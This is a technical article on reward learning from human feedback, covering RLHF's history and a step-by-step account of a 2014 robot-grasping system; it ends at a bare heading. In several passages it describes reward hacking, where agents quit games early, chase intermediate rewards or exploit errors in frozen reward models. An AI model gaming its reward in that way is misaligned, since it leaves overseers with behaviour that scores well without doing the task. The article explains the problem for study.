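# Learning a reward model from human ratings while the agent trains on it

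## How the method works and where it came from

Reward learning from human feedback is a method for training a machine on a task when no formula measures success well. A person, the instructor, judges some of the machine's attempts. A statistical model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and the machine uses the predictions as its reward while it practises. Practice changes the machine's behaviour, so the instructor keeps judging new attempts and the reward model keeps learning from the new judgements. Researchers in robotics and machine learning built early versions between about 2009 and 2014. The idea later became a common way to train language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

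### One robot hand, and the trouble with rewards

In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel, Viering and colleagues gave a robot arm with a five-fingered hand the task of picking up a small, heavy box. A rule called the policy chooses the positions of the finger joints, and it has parameters, numbers that training can adjust. One attempt, from start to end, is a rollout. After a rollout the robot receives a single number, the reward, which should be high for a good grasp and low for a bad one. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the average reward. In symbols, if τ is the record of a rollout and R(τ) is its reward, the goal is to find the policy that maximizes the expected reward E[R(τ)].

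The rules of a board game supply the reward R by defining who wins. In grasping, an engineer has to write R, which is hard even for experts. Robotics has many formulas for grasp stability, but Daniel and colleagues note that in earlier experiments these formulas produced worse grasps than those a person taught by physically guiding the robot. With their own hand-written reward, which aimed for a certain total force across the fingers, the robot lifted the box off the table but did not keep it in its original orientation.

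*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off that explains part of the difficulty. A reward given only for final success matches the goal but is rare, and an unskilled agent (the system under training) may never earn it. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards for things that usually go with success, but the agent can then collect those without doing the task. The survey's examples include agents that pursued intermediate rewards and never reached the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid penalties. This is usually called reward hacking.

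### Judging instead of demonstrating

An alternative is to show the robot what to do, which works well for some skills. For others, the demonstrator would first have to become an expert. Daniel and colleagues give the example of teaching a robot to throw a basketball. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, add that demonstration is also difficult when a robot has more motors than a person can steer through a simple interface. Robots with bodies quite unlike a human's pose the same problem.

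Someone who could never control a hand's fifteen finger joints remotely can still easily see that the box it holds is slipping. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases its whole research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The paper also says the assumption fails for some tasks. A bare yes-or-no answer is about as hard to check as to give, and an unaided person cannot say much about a page of machine code or a folded protein.

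Judgements that are easy to make can still be inaccurate. Earlier studies report considerable noise in people's ratings of robot actions, so Daniel and colleagues, who cite them, model each rating as the instructor's real opinion plus a random error.

The instructor could in principle supply the reward directly by giving each rollout a number. But modern reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that direct human reward at that scale would take too much human effort. A reward model removes most of the labour, because it can score every rollout while the instructor judges a small share of them. In each trial, the robot hand made 150 grasps and the instructor was asked for between six and 27 ratings.

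The reward model can use a few measured quantities, called outcome features, instead of the whole rollout. In the grasping system, these were the forces at the fingertips. A prediction R̂(o) replaces the true reward R(τ), where o = φ(τ) is the list of features computed from the rollout. A function of a few numbers is much easier to learn from a dozen ratings than a function of every joint angle at every instant. But someone must choose the features, and Daniel and colleagues assume that a good choice is available.

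### The loop

With a reward model in place, training runs as follows:

```
start with an initial policy and no judgements; then repeat:
    act       run the current policy for a batch of rollouts
    select    choose which of these rollouts the instructor should judge
    ask       collect the judgements and add them to the earlier ones
    fit       train the reward model on all judgements so far
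    update    change the policy so that its predicted reward rises
```

One pass through these lines is a round, and each request for a judgement is a query. A judgement may be a number, as in the grasping work, or a choice between two pieces of behaviour, as in the 2017 work. If the reward model's uncertainty is already fairly low for everything in the batch, the selection step picks nothing to query and the system moves on.

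The fit step is ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The update step is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that R̂ replaces the usual hand-written R. This makes the parts fairly interchangeable. For example, an engineer can put in a stronger policy learner without changing the reward model.

The steps are less strictly ordered than pseudocode suggests. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel: running the agent, asking people for judgements, and fitting the reward model. The processes exchanged rollouts, judgements and updated reward-model parameters, so the agent did not have to stop and wait for a person.

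### Why the two learners depend on each other

The reward model can learn what separates a good grasp from a mediocre one only if the instructor has rated some of both. An untrained policy is likely to produce neither, since the hand misses the box, pushes it, or drops it at once. Daniel and colleagues therefore argue that fitting the reward model on rollouts from the initial policy is not enough, because the training data would contain no good samples. The policy, in turn, has only the reward model to guide it toward good grasps, so the two have to improve together.

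The method avoids circularity because the reward model only has to rank the current attempts roughly, not be right everywhere from the start. Suppose the instructor rates on a scale from −1000 to 1000, and the first batch runs from −900 for a clean miss to −600 for a box that leaves the table for a moment. These ratings contain no information about excellent grasps, but they suggest that contact with several fingers is better than contact with none, which is enough to push the policy towards grasps that sometimes hold. The instructor then rates a few of those, and the reward model learns a distinction it had no data for one round earlier. Daniel and colleagues conclude that an approximate reward model is enough at first, and that ratings should lie closer together around the good grasps once the policy begins to settle.

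The same mechanism can also lead the policy to bad behaviour. If the reward model predicts a high value for an odd grasp that nobody has rated, the update step moves the policy towards that grasp, because the step is designed only to increase predicted reward. While queries continue, the instructor may see the grasp and give it a low rating. A frozen reward model, which stops learning while the policy trains on it, can't be corrected this way, and Leike and colleagues report that agents in early experiments learned to exploit frozen models. The difference between the behaviour that people have rated and the behaviour that the policy now produces is called distribution shift. Keeping the reward model accurate despite this shift is the central problem of the method.

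Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so a clumsy lift that earns praise at first would not earn it an hour later. Leike and colleagues, citing other studies, likewise write that people often give rewards that depend on the agent's current policy. If so, old ratings can be out of date as well as too few, and adding new ones does not entirely fix the problem.

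### From button presses to RLHF

The method has no single inventor. Knox and Stone's 2009 system TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, included several of its parts. A trainer watched an agent play and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. A supervised model learned to predict this signal for each possible action and kept learning as new key presses came in. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Most of the self-taught programs in the comparison had learned almost nothing by then, although the best of them reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

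TAMER's agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted approval at that moment. It never adds up future rewards, so TAMER stops short of full reinforcement learning. Knox and Stone defended this by arguing that an attentive trainer has already considered where an action will lead. This requires the trainer to know during the game which moves will turn out well. In the loop described above, the instructor instead judges the outcome, and the learning algorithm has to work out which actions were responsible.

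Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, moved to judgements of whole attempts. Their robot demonstrated a policy, and an expert ranked it against earlier ones. A model learned from the rankings to estimate how good a policy was, and a search procedure used the estimate to propose the next candidate. The intended application was swarm robotics, where many small robots act together and the designer often cannot say what any single robot should do. The expert only had to judge which of two behaviours came closer to the goal. Akrour and colleagues wanted the whole process to take between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings. They noted that the estimate was relative to the policies seen so far, so a situation rated highly early in training could lose its value once the expert had seen better behaviour.

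Kaufmann and colleagues date preference-based reinforcement learning to this paper and to independent work by Cheng and colleagues in the same year. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) later added active learning, in which the system chooses the comparisons worth requesting.

The grasping work of 2014 replaced rankings with numerical ratings, on a real robot hand, and used a reward model that also reported how uncertain it was. That uncertainty decided when to ask the instructor. Two years later the work turned up in a paper about AI accidents. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed "scalable oversight" among five research problems: how to train a system properly when the real measure of success costs too much to apply to every attempt. Their example was a cleaning robot whose owner might need hours to inspect an office thoroughly. One remedy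 they considered was to show the agent its reward on a small fraction of attempts and have a model estimate the rest, with some allowance for the lower confidence of an estimate. They called this supervised reward learning and cited the grasping paper as a version of it with direct human feedback as the reward. (Active reward learning, the grasping paper's own title, was the next item on their list.)

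In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the method at a larger scale. They wrote that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour's group, and they chose queries based on uncertainty in a similar way to Daniel's. Earlier preference work had dealt with small problems and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between clips one or two seconds long. The following year, Leike and colleagues turned the approach into a research agenda called reward modelling. They described it as separating what to achieve, which the reward model learns, from how to achieve it, which the policy learns. When training goes wrong, an engineer can then ask whether the reward model or the policy is at fault. Leike and colleagues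 did not promise success, and thought that agents exploiting errors in the reward model might be the approach's greatest weakness.

The name RLHF became common only in the early 2020s, with language models, and it is used loosely. Kaufmann and colleagues apply it to numerical ratings as well as comparisons, so it includes the grasping robot, which their definition of preference-based reinforcement learning excludes. Accounts also differ on whether RLHF is still a loop. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) defines it as iterative. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline as three phases in order: supervised training on good examples, fitting a reward model to a static set of comparisons, then reinforcement learning against that model. The third phase does not send new text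 back to the raters. A penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model, keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate.

### Two methods that are easy to confuse with it

Inverse reinforcement learning also learns a reward from people, but infers it from demonstrations of the task. It therefore needs someone who can do the task reasonably well, and according to Kaufmann and colleagues, it is hard to train an agent this way that outperforms the demonstrator. People also usually give demonstrations before training, whereas an instructor can judge whatever the policy has just started doing.

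Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons as RLHF but does not train a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under the KL penalty, a reward and its best policy π determine each other, apart from a term in the reward that is the same for every answer y to a prompt x. The rest of the reward equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π_ref is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. Supervised training on the comparisons can therefore adjust the policy directly, without reinforcement learning, and the reward is only implicit in the policy.

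## The 2014 grasping system, step by step

The grasping system that Daniel and colleagues built in Darmstadt has every part of the loop, and each part is small enough to check by hand. The policy is a probability distribution over the positions of the robot's 15 finger joints, and the reward model has only a few inputs.

### The hand, the box and the ratings

The robot was a KUKA lightweight arm with seven joints and a five-fingered hand from DLR, the German aerospace centre. It had no camera, no information about the object, and no sensors to show where the fingers touched, a setup roboticists call blind grasping. For each grasp, the system calculated the force at each fingertip from the joint torques and the geometry of the hand. The reward model received only the magnitudes of these forces, presumably one number per finger.

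The object was a cardboard box measuring 7.5 by 5.5 by 2 centimetres. It contained two metal bars weighing 350 grams in total, which made it too heavy for the hand to lift with a very unstable grip or by squashing the cardboard.

The instructor rated grasps on a scale from −1000 to 1000. Daniel and colleagues accepted that people are better at comparing two things than at scoring one, but a comparison conveys only one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer. They cite a 1956 review in which the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when they judge something that varies in one dimension. A numerical rating also lets the instructor show how much better one grasp is than another. Still, 3.9 bits correspond to about 15 distinguishable levels, and the scale has 2,001 whole numbers. The gap between a 610 and a 640 probably means very little, so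 the reward model has to treat every rating as approximate.

### Predicting the rating of an unrated grasp

The reward model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value at a new point from known values at nearby points. Each prediction comes with a standard deviation that measures the prediction's uncertainty. Daniel and colleagues assume that the random error in a rating has mean zero and variance β.

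The model needs a rule for how much one grasp's reward reveals about another's. This rule is the covariance function

k(o, o′) = θ₀² exp(−‖o − o′‖² / 2θ₁²)

where ‖o − o′‖ is the distance between the two lists of forces. The quantity θ₀ is the standard deviation of rewards before anyone has rated anything. The length scale θ₁ sets how quickly the connection between two grasps fades as their forces move apart.

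Suppose the instructor has rated n grasps. Let r be the list of their ratings, and let K be the n-by-n table of covariances between them, with β added along the diagonal to account for noise. For a new outcome o, let c be the list of its covariances with the n rated grasps. The predicted rating μ and its variance σ² are then:

```
μ(o)  = cᵀ K⁻¹ r
σ²(o) = k(o, o) − cᵀ K⁻¹ c
```

The first formula is a weighted sum of the existing ratings. The second starts from the prior variance θ₀² and subtracts an amount that grows as the rated grasps get closer to the new one. The second formula does not use the ratings in r, so a low rating reduces the uncertainty as much as a high one. The policy learner uses μ as its reward, and the query step uses σ.

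Far from every rated grasp, c is close to zero, and the prediction returns to 0, the middle of the rating scale. Early on, when every rated grasp is a failure at around −800, an unfamiliar grasp therefore gets a higher prediction than a familiar one, which encourages the policy to try something else. Once the instructor has rated some grasps at 700, unfamiliar grasps get lower predictions than those, so the policy is pushed to stay near them. This gives some protection against distribution shift, but it comes from where zero lies on the scale, not from anything the model has learned about grasping.

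The system also has to estimate θ₀, θ₁ and β from the ratings. In the trial with the fewest queries it had only six ratings, so the estimated noise, and everything that depends on it, must have been rough.

### When the robot requests a rating

After each batch of grasps, the system scores each grasp with an acquisition function to find the one most worth rating. On the robot, this function was the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a grasp is better than the best one rated so far.

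The system can choose only among grasps that the hand has already made. In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, a set of methods for finding the maximum of an unknown function that is slow or difficult to evaluate, the algorithm can pick any input. Here the inputs are fingertip forces, and the system has no model of which joint positions would produce a given pattern of forces, or whether the hand could produce it at all.

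If the highest-scoring grasp already has a rating, the system requests nothing more in that round. If it has none, the system compares its uncertainty about the grasp with the estimated noise in the instructor's ratings, and requests a rating only if

σ(o) / √β > λ

where λ is a threshold that the researchers choose. The test is there because a new grasp can seem slightly better than the old ones purely through noise, and another rating would then add little. On the robot, Daniel and colleagues set λ to 3, a stricter threshold than the values that performed best in their simulations.

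When a grasp passes the test, the robot repeats it for the instructor to rate. The system adds the rating to its data, updates the Gaussian process and searches again, so one round can produce several queries or none. The paper's algorithm listing pairs the new rating with the forces from the original grasp. The repeated grasp may produce slightly different forces, and the noise term presumably accounts for the difference.

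An invented example with a single force shows how the test behaves. Let the prior deviation θ₀ be 500, the noise deviation √β be 50, and the length scale θ₁ be 2 newtons. The instructor has given one rating, 400 for a grasp at 5 newtons. For a grasp at 6 newtons, the calculation is:

```
k(6, 5) = 500² × exp(−1² / (2 × 2²))       ≈ 220,600
K       = 500² + 50²                       = 252,500
μ(6)    = 220,600 / 252,500 × 400          ≈ 350
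σ²(6)   = 250,000 − 220,600² / 252,500     ≈ 57,200
σ(6)    ≈ 239,   and   239 / 50            ≈ 4.8
```

The ratio is above 3, so the robot requests a rating. The same calculation at other forces gives:

| Force of the new grasp | Predicted rating | Standard deviation | Ratio to noise | Above λ = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 N | 384 | 132 | 2.6 | no |
| 6 N | 350 | 239 | 4.8 | yes |
| 7 N | 240 | 399 | 8.0 | yes |
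| 10 N | 17 | 500 | 10.0 | yes |

One rating therefore covers all grasps within about 0.6 newtons of it. Suppose the instructor gives the 6-newton grasp a 600. At 7 newtons, the predicted rating jumps from 240 to about 610, and the ratio drops from 8.0 to 3.4. The new prediction is higher than either rating because the model continues the upward trend from 5 to 6 newtons. This extrapolation helps by directing the policy towards grasps better than any the instructor has seen, but it can also be wrong. If the box buckles at 7 newtons, the model will keep predicting a good grasp there until the instructor rates a grasp at that force.

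The algorithm listing prints the ratio as σ/β, while the text has σ/√β. The text must be right, because the other formulas require β to be a variance. In the example, σ/β could never exceed 500/2500, or 0.2, so the robot would never request a rating. *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, the 2015 journal version by Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, adds β to the predicted variance. The two ratios in the example then become about 4.9 at 6 newtons and 2.8 at 5.5, which leads to the same decisions. With this change the ratio is always above 1, so a threshold of 1 or lower would exclude nothing.

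### Changing the policy in limited steps

The system learns its policy with REPS, the method introduced in *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010). The policy starts as a Gaussian distribution over the 15 joint positions, with a randomly chosen centre, and each grasp is a random draw from it. Each update moves the distribution towards the draws with high predicted rewards.

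Peters and colleagues designed REPS to avoid a common failure. If an update keeps the best action seen so far and discards the rest, the policy stops exploring and often settles quickly on something mediocre. REPS instead looks for the distribution p with the highest expected reward, on the condition that p stays close to the distribution q that produced the data:

maximise E_p[R] subject to KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) ≤ ε

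The limit ε is a number that the researchers choose. The solution gives each grasp i in the batch a weight proportional to exp((Rᵢ − V)/η), where Rᵢ is its predicted reward. V is a baseline for the situation in which the grasp began, and it cancels out if every attempt begins in the same situation. The algorithm computes η from ε by minimising a second function, which in that simple case is

g(η) = ηε + η log[(1/N) Σ exp(Rᵢ/η)]

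for N grasps. It then fits a new Gaussian distribution to the weighted grasps, and this becomes the next policy.

Suppose three grasps have predicted rewards of 400, 200 and 0. With η at 200, they receive 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the weight, and the KL divergence from equal weights is about 0.27. With η at 1000, they receive 40, 33 and 27 per cent, and the divergence is 0.013. A small ε therefore requires a large η, which makes the policy favour the best grasp only slightly over the worst.

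*Learning Hierarchical Policies from Human Ratings* (Daniel, 2016) illustrates the choice of ε with a simple two-dimensional problem. With very small steps, the policy takes too long to reach the optimum. With very large ones, it jumps to the best samples, stops exploring and never reaches the optimum. Peters and colleagues warn that too large an ε can destroy the policy, and that the right size depends on the problem and the number of samples.

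The limit also helps with reward learning. The Gaussian process predicts well only near grasps that the instructor has rated, so those ratings become useless if the policy moves to a distant region. Daniel and colleagues chose REPS partly because its successive policies change smoothly, which keeps earlier ratings informative.

The limit on joint positions also limits how much the forces, which the reward model works with, can change. As long as the hand converts joint positions into forces in the same way, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of forces can't be larger than the divergence between the old and new distributions of joint positions. This follows from the data processing inequality, but the limit is only approximate here because REPS estimates the divergence from a small batch. Also, ε limits each round separately, so ten small steps can take the policy far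 from the grasps rated first, and the instructor still has to rate new ones as training goes on.

Limiting the steps does not guarantee a good result either. Peters and colleagues also tried REPS on a simulated table-tennis robot that had to choose among many strokes. When the starting policy succeeded about 24 per cent of the time, training could stall at a success rate of about 39 per cent. With a better starting policy, the success rate reached as much as 59 per cent.

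Daniel and colleagues also tried a different kind of policy learner, a Bayesian policy gradient, in place of REPS. Both versions learned a simulated task in which a movement had to pass through a given point. Within each round, the paper's prose puts the instructor's grasp ratings before the policy update, but its algorithm listing puts them after. The order in the prose makes more sense because the model predicts 0 for every grasp until the first rating, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from.

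### Three trials, and a broken thumb

Daniel and colleagues ran three trials, each with ten rounds of 15 grasps. They had no correct reward function to measure progress, so they scored the grasps after the experiments. A grasp scored −1 if the hand failed to lift the box or the box slipped when someone disturbed it slightly, 0 if the grasp was stable but the box had tilted, and 1 if it was stable and the box kept its orientation. Neither the policy nor the reward model used these scores, so errors in the reward model could not inflate them.

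The robot learned a successful grasp in all three trials. The first needed six ratings, one for every 25 grasps, and the second needed 12.

The third trial needed 27 ratings because the outermost joint of the thumb malfunctioned after about 80 grasps. Performance had risen quickly until then, but it fell when the hand could no longer reproduce the forces that had received good ratings. The policy therefore moved towards a different kind of grasp, which produced forces far from any the instructor had rated. The standard deviation of the predictions rose, more grasps passed the query test, and the system requested several new ratings in a short period. These ratings made the reward model accurate for the new kind of grasp, and the robot's performance recovered within the same 150 attempts.

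This accident is the experiment's best evidence on distribution shift. The KL limit could not have prevented the problem, because the same joint positions now produced different forces. The query test responded even though no one had told the system that the thumb had failed. Daniel and colleagues conclude that the approach is robust to sudden changes such as a mechanical failure.

One broken joint is limited evidence for that conclusion. The recovery also depended on the fault changing the measured forces. If a different fault had let the box tilt while the fingertip forces stayed in their usual range, the reward model would have kept predicting high ratings with a low standard deviation, and the system would not have consulted the instructor.

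### A hand-written reward for comparison

The hand-written reward used the same fingertip forces as the reward model and aimed for a certain total force. By the end of each of the first two trials with this reward, the robot picked up the box reliably. In the third, it succeeded in ten of the last 15 grasps, and Daniel and colleagues expected that more rounds would have made the third trial as reliable as the first two. However, the box still tilted with this reward.

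A likely reason is that the total force doesn't show how the load is divided among the fingers. It can be the same whether all the fingers share the load or one finger carries most of it, and those two grasps can hold a box at quite different angles. The Gaussian process received each finger's force separately. Neither reward included a measurement of orientation, but the instructor could see the box tilt, and the ratings let the model learn which patterns of force went with a level box.

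The comparison is a little unfair to hand-written rewards. Daniel and colleagues describe theirs as naive, and an engineer who spent more time on it might have set a separate target for each finger. They showed that a few ratings can beat a quick formula, but they did not test the best formula someone could write for this hand.

### The pestle

The reward model uses only forces, so it contains nothing specific to a box. Daniel and colleagues tested whether it would work on another object, a wooden pestle 18 centimetres long, with a radius of 1.5 centimetres at the thin end and 2.25 at the thick end. They gave a new Gaussian process the ratings from the first box trial and started a new training run, requesting no more ratings. The hand had to find different joint positions that produced similar forces, and it learned to hold the pestle reliably.

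The first box trial had used six queries, so the robot learned to grasp the pestle from about six ratings, all of them for grasps of the box. The reward model was also frozen throughout, and policies often learn to exploit a frozen model's errors. This policy may not have done so because, with so few inputs, it had few ways to produce an odd outcome with a high predicted reward. It may also have helped that predictions return to 0 far from the rated grasps, which is a poor reward once some ratings are high. The experiment doesn't directly support either explanation. It was a single run with an object that Daniel and colleagues describe as similar in size to the first.

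### Comparisons in simulation

Daniel and colleagues used simulated tasks to study questions that need far more repetitions than a real hand allows, and ran most settings ten times. In the main task, a flat arm with five links had to reach a target, and the policy had 100 parameters. A program replaced the instructor and calculated each rating as 1000 minus 100 times the distance to the target, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 20. Learning went much the same way when a person gave the ratings.

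The reward model received the arm's five joint angles as input, so it had to learn how they determine the position of the arm's tip. Receiving that position directly would have made the task easy.

The first comparison was with Bayesian optimisation without a separate policy learner. It fits a Gaussian process from the policy parameters to the reward, and needs a rating for every attempt. After 50 ratings it had not found a good solution, and active reward learning was significantly better (p < 0.05). The number of inputs explains much of the difference, since a function of five joint angles is far easier to learn than a function of 100 policy parameters.

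This comparison counts ratings, not attempts. Bayesian optimisation made 50 attempts for its 50 ratings, while active reward learning could also practise on many unrated attempts. Counting ratings is right if a person's time is the main constraint, but it overstates the advantage of active reward learning if each attempt wears out an expensive robot.

The second comparison was with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which learns from demonstrations. A simulated movement had to pass through one or two given points, and the policy had 20 parameters. Daniel and colleagues supplied slightly inaccurate demonstrations, which passed within 0.1 units of the points. The table gives the average reward of the best policy after five, ten and 20 interactions. An interaction is a demonstration for inverse reinforcement learning and a rating for the other method.

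| Task and method | 5 interactions | 10 interactions | 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point, ratings | 995.2 | 999.2 | 999.2 |
| One point, demonstrations | 983.0 | 977.3 | 984.0 |
| Two points, ratings | 970.7 | 998.0 | 999.1 |
| Two points, demonstrations | 994.1 | 996.0 | 996.0 |

Ratings gave the better result in five of the six cases. Demonstrations did much better in the other, the harder task with only five interactions. That makes sense because a demonstration shows roughly where to go, while a rating only scores a place that the policy has already found. With more interactions, small errors in the demonstrations probably limited that method's results. All the averages are close to 1000, though, so the differences are small.

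### Limits of the experiment

The system needed few ratings because the features Daniel and colleagues chose in advance, a few forces, happened to contain enough information to separate a level box from a tilted one. Otherwise, extra ratings would not have helped, because two grasps with identical forces always get the same prediction. In the 2015 version, Daniel and colleagues use a covariance function that can learn how much each feature matters. This helps when some features are irrelevant, but it can't supply a missing one, and it adds quantities to estimate from the same few ratings.

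The reward model also scores a grasp as a whole. Olsthoorn (2017), in *Segmented active reward learning*, notes that existing versions of the method use information from complete movements without regard for time. This hardly matters for one short grasp, but in a longer task a single rating would not indicate which part of the movement had gone wrong.

The real-robot evidence for grasping comes from three trials with one box and one trial with one pestle. A hardware fault disrupted one of the box trials. In a later Darmstadt thesis, Pinsler notes that earlier work learned a reward model for only one type of grasp, which leaves out much of the variety in grasps that real objects require.

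According to the 2015 version, the human experts who rated the grasps were also the paper's authors. They knew how the reward model worked and which forces it received, and they probably had a clear, shared idea of a good grasp, which would tend to make their ratings more consistent than a stranger's. Noisier ratings would raise the estimate of β. Because the query test divides by √β, the robot would then request fewer ratings from the people whose individual ratings are least reliable. Daniel and colleagues left to future work the question of how well non-experts could train the robot.

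## Collecting feedback and fitting the reward model

The instructor can rate a rollout, choose the better of two, or mark a single rollout as a success or a failure. Each type of feedback needs its own loss function, which measures how badly the reward model's predictions fit the judgements. People also make different mistakes with each type.

### What one judgement contains

| Judgement | Information | Effort | Typical errors |
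|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1.6 to 3.9 bits, by Miller's estimate | watch one rollout, pick a point on a scale | people use the scale differently, and their use of it drifts |
| Comparison | at most 1 bit, or 1.6 with a "tie" option | watch two rollouts, pick one | near-random answers when the two are close |
| Success label | at most 1 bit | watch one rollout, answer yes or no | inconsistent answers on borderline cases |

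A success label often provides very little information. If one rollout in 20 succeeds, a label carries about 0.29 bits on average, because nearly every label is "failure". Success labels also can't rank two failures, and nearly all of an untrained policy's rollouts are failures.

*Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) made the label finer by having a person try to pull away each object that a simulated robot picked up. The robot received 0 for a failed grasp, 1 for a grasp that survived the pull, and an intermediate value, 1 − α, if the person pulled the object away. When the object was a stick, grasps learned this way succeeded 62 to 84 per cent of the time under random disturbances, compared with 18 per cent for a robot trained without an adversary. For one of the nut-shaped objects, the pulling made no difference. A program that did the pulling was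 about as useful as a person overall, so the benefit probably came from the harder test and not from human judgement.

### Do people compare better than they rate?

Daniel and colleagues preferred ratings partly because a comparison does not show how much better one grasp is than another. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, add that an instructor comparing two poor rollouts can at best call them equal, which does not convey that both are bad.

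In the experiments in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), people's scores were often significantly noisier than their comparisons. Someone might give two similar grasps a 610 and a 640 in either order on different days, yet pick the same one every time when they appear side by side. Any two ratings can be turned into a comparison by checking which is higher, but the paper points out that this makes ratings at least as good as comparisons only if people make the same errors in both forms. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also reports experiments that contradict this assumption of equal error. The 2014 paper concludes that comparisons give the more accurate estimates when their noise is low enough.

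The disagreement is over whether the extra reliability of comparisons makes up for the lost detail, and that depends on how people actually behave.

In the cleanest recent test, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with each expert both comparing and rating the same paintings. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings built from ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and aesthetic quality. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the numbers. The result may not hold for a finer scale, because the experts rated from 1 to 5, which forces many of the 50 paintings in a category into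 ties. Experts can also agree and be wrong, although it is hard to say what being wrong would mean for paintings.

The evidence on effort favours ratings over comparisons. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) asked the same people how demanding they found each form, and Kharyal and colleagues summarise the result as less mental effort and more success with ratings. In their own study, eight people gave 100 ratings per task to simulated robot movements and reported an average workload of 2.05 out of 7. This shows that rating was easy, but not that it was easier than comparing, because nobody in that study made comparisons. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) says people assume that comparisons are easier, and Christiano and colleagues claimed this only for some domains. Their contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison.

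Kharyal and colleagues also compared ratings and comparisons in simulation, with equal numbers of judgements. In four of six tasks, their rating method reached significantly higher final performance than every other method, including three preference-based ones. But a program calculated the judgements from the task's true reward, so they contained none of the human error that the argument for comparisons depends on.

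In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users got 12.8 per cent of ordinary pairwise comparisons wrong, presumably as judged by the task's true reward. An interface that let them work with groups of rollouts lowered this to 10.8 per cent. If errors were equally likely in every pair, the 12.8 per cent rate would reduce the information in a comparison from 1 bit to about 0.45 bits.

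Some of these errors may occur because raters disagree with the reward formula. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's total reward displayed above it. Most of them still sometimes preferred the lower-scoring clip because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The display was meant to help with ambiguous pairs, so the volunteers' answers for those pairs may partly reflect the displayed rewards.

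Ratings give more detail than comparisons, which probably makes them the better choice when a robot can make only a dozen queries. With many raters, comparisons seem better because they remove differences in how people use a scale.

### A loss for each form

Training adjusts the reward model to make the total loss over all judgements as small as possible. With natural logarithms, the usual losses for one judgement are:

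```
rating r              (r − R̂)²

success label y       −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]
(1 or 0)              where p = 1 / (1 + exp(−R̂))

comparison,           −log P
first one chosen      where P = exp(R̂₁) / (exp(R̂₁) + exp(R̂₂))
```

Squared error punishes large misses heavily. A prediction that is off by 50 points costs 2,500, and one that is off by 500 costs 250,000, as much as a hundred of the smaller misses. One slip of the instructor's hand can therefore distort the whole fit. (The Gaussian process in the grasping system rests on the same assumption of normally distributed error.)

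Squared error also treats the step from 200 to 400 as equal to the step from 400 to 600. If the instructor only means "bad", "okay" and "good", the order of the classes is safer to use than their spacing. Kharyal and colleagues take one rollout from each class, rank them by predicted reward, and apply squared error to the ranks. If the true classes are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Ranks change in jumps and give no useful gradient for training, so the method uses a smooth approximation of them.

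The loss for success labels is cross-entropy, computed from the predicted probability of success p. If p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the rollout succeeds and 2.30 when it fails.

The formula for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. Suppose the reward model predicts 2 for one rollout and 1 for another. The predicted probability that the instructor prefers the first is

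P = e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11 ≈ 0.73

and if the instructor does choose it, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the instructor chooses the other, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows or reverses the gap. Christiano and colleagues count a tie as half a choice for each rollout, which gives 0.81 here and pulls the two predictions together. They discard pairs that the instructor could not compare.

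This model can recover some of the strength of preference that a single comparison does not show. The best-fitting gap is 1 if instructors choose the first rollout 73 times in 100, and about 2.9 if they choose it 95 times. The fitted gap therefore depends on how often people waver or disagree. If they never do, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the fitted size depends mostly on when training stops or on a penalty against large values. Estimating these frequencies takes many judgements of similar pairs, so the objection of Daniel and colleagues is strongest when few judgements are available, as in their case.

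### What the reward model receives

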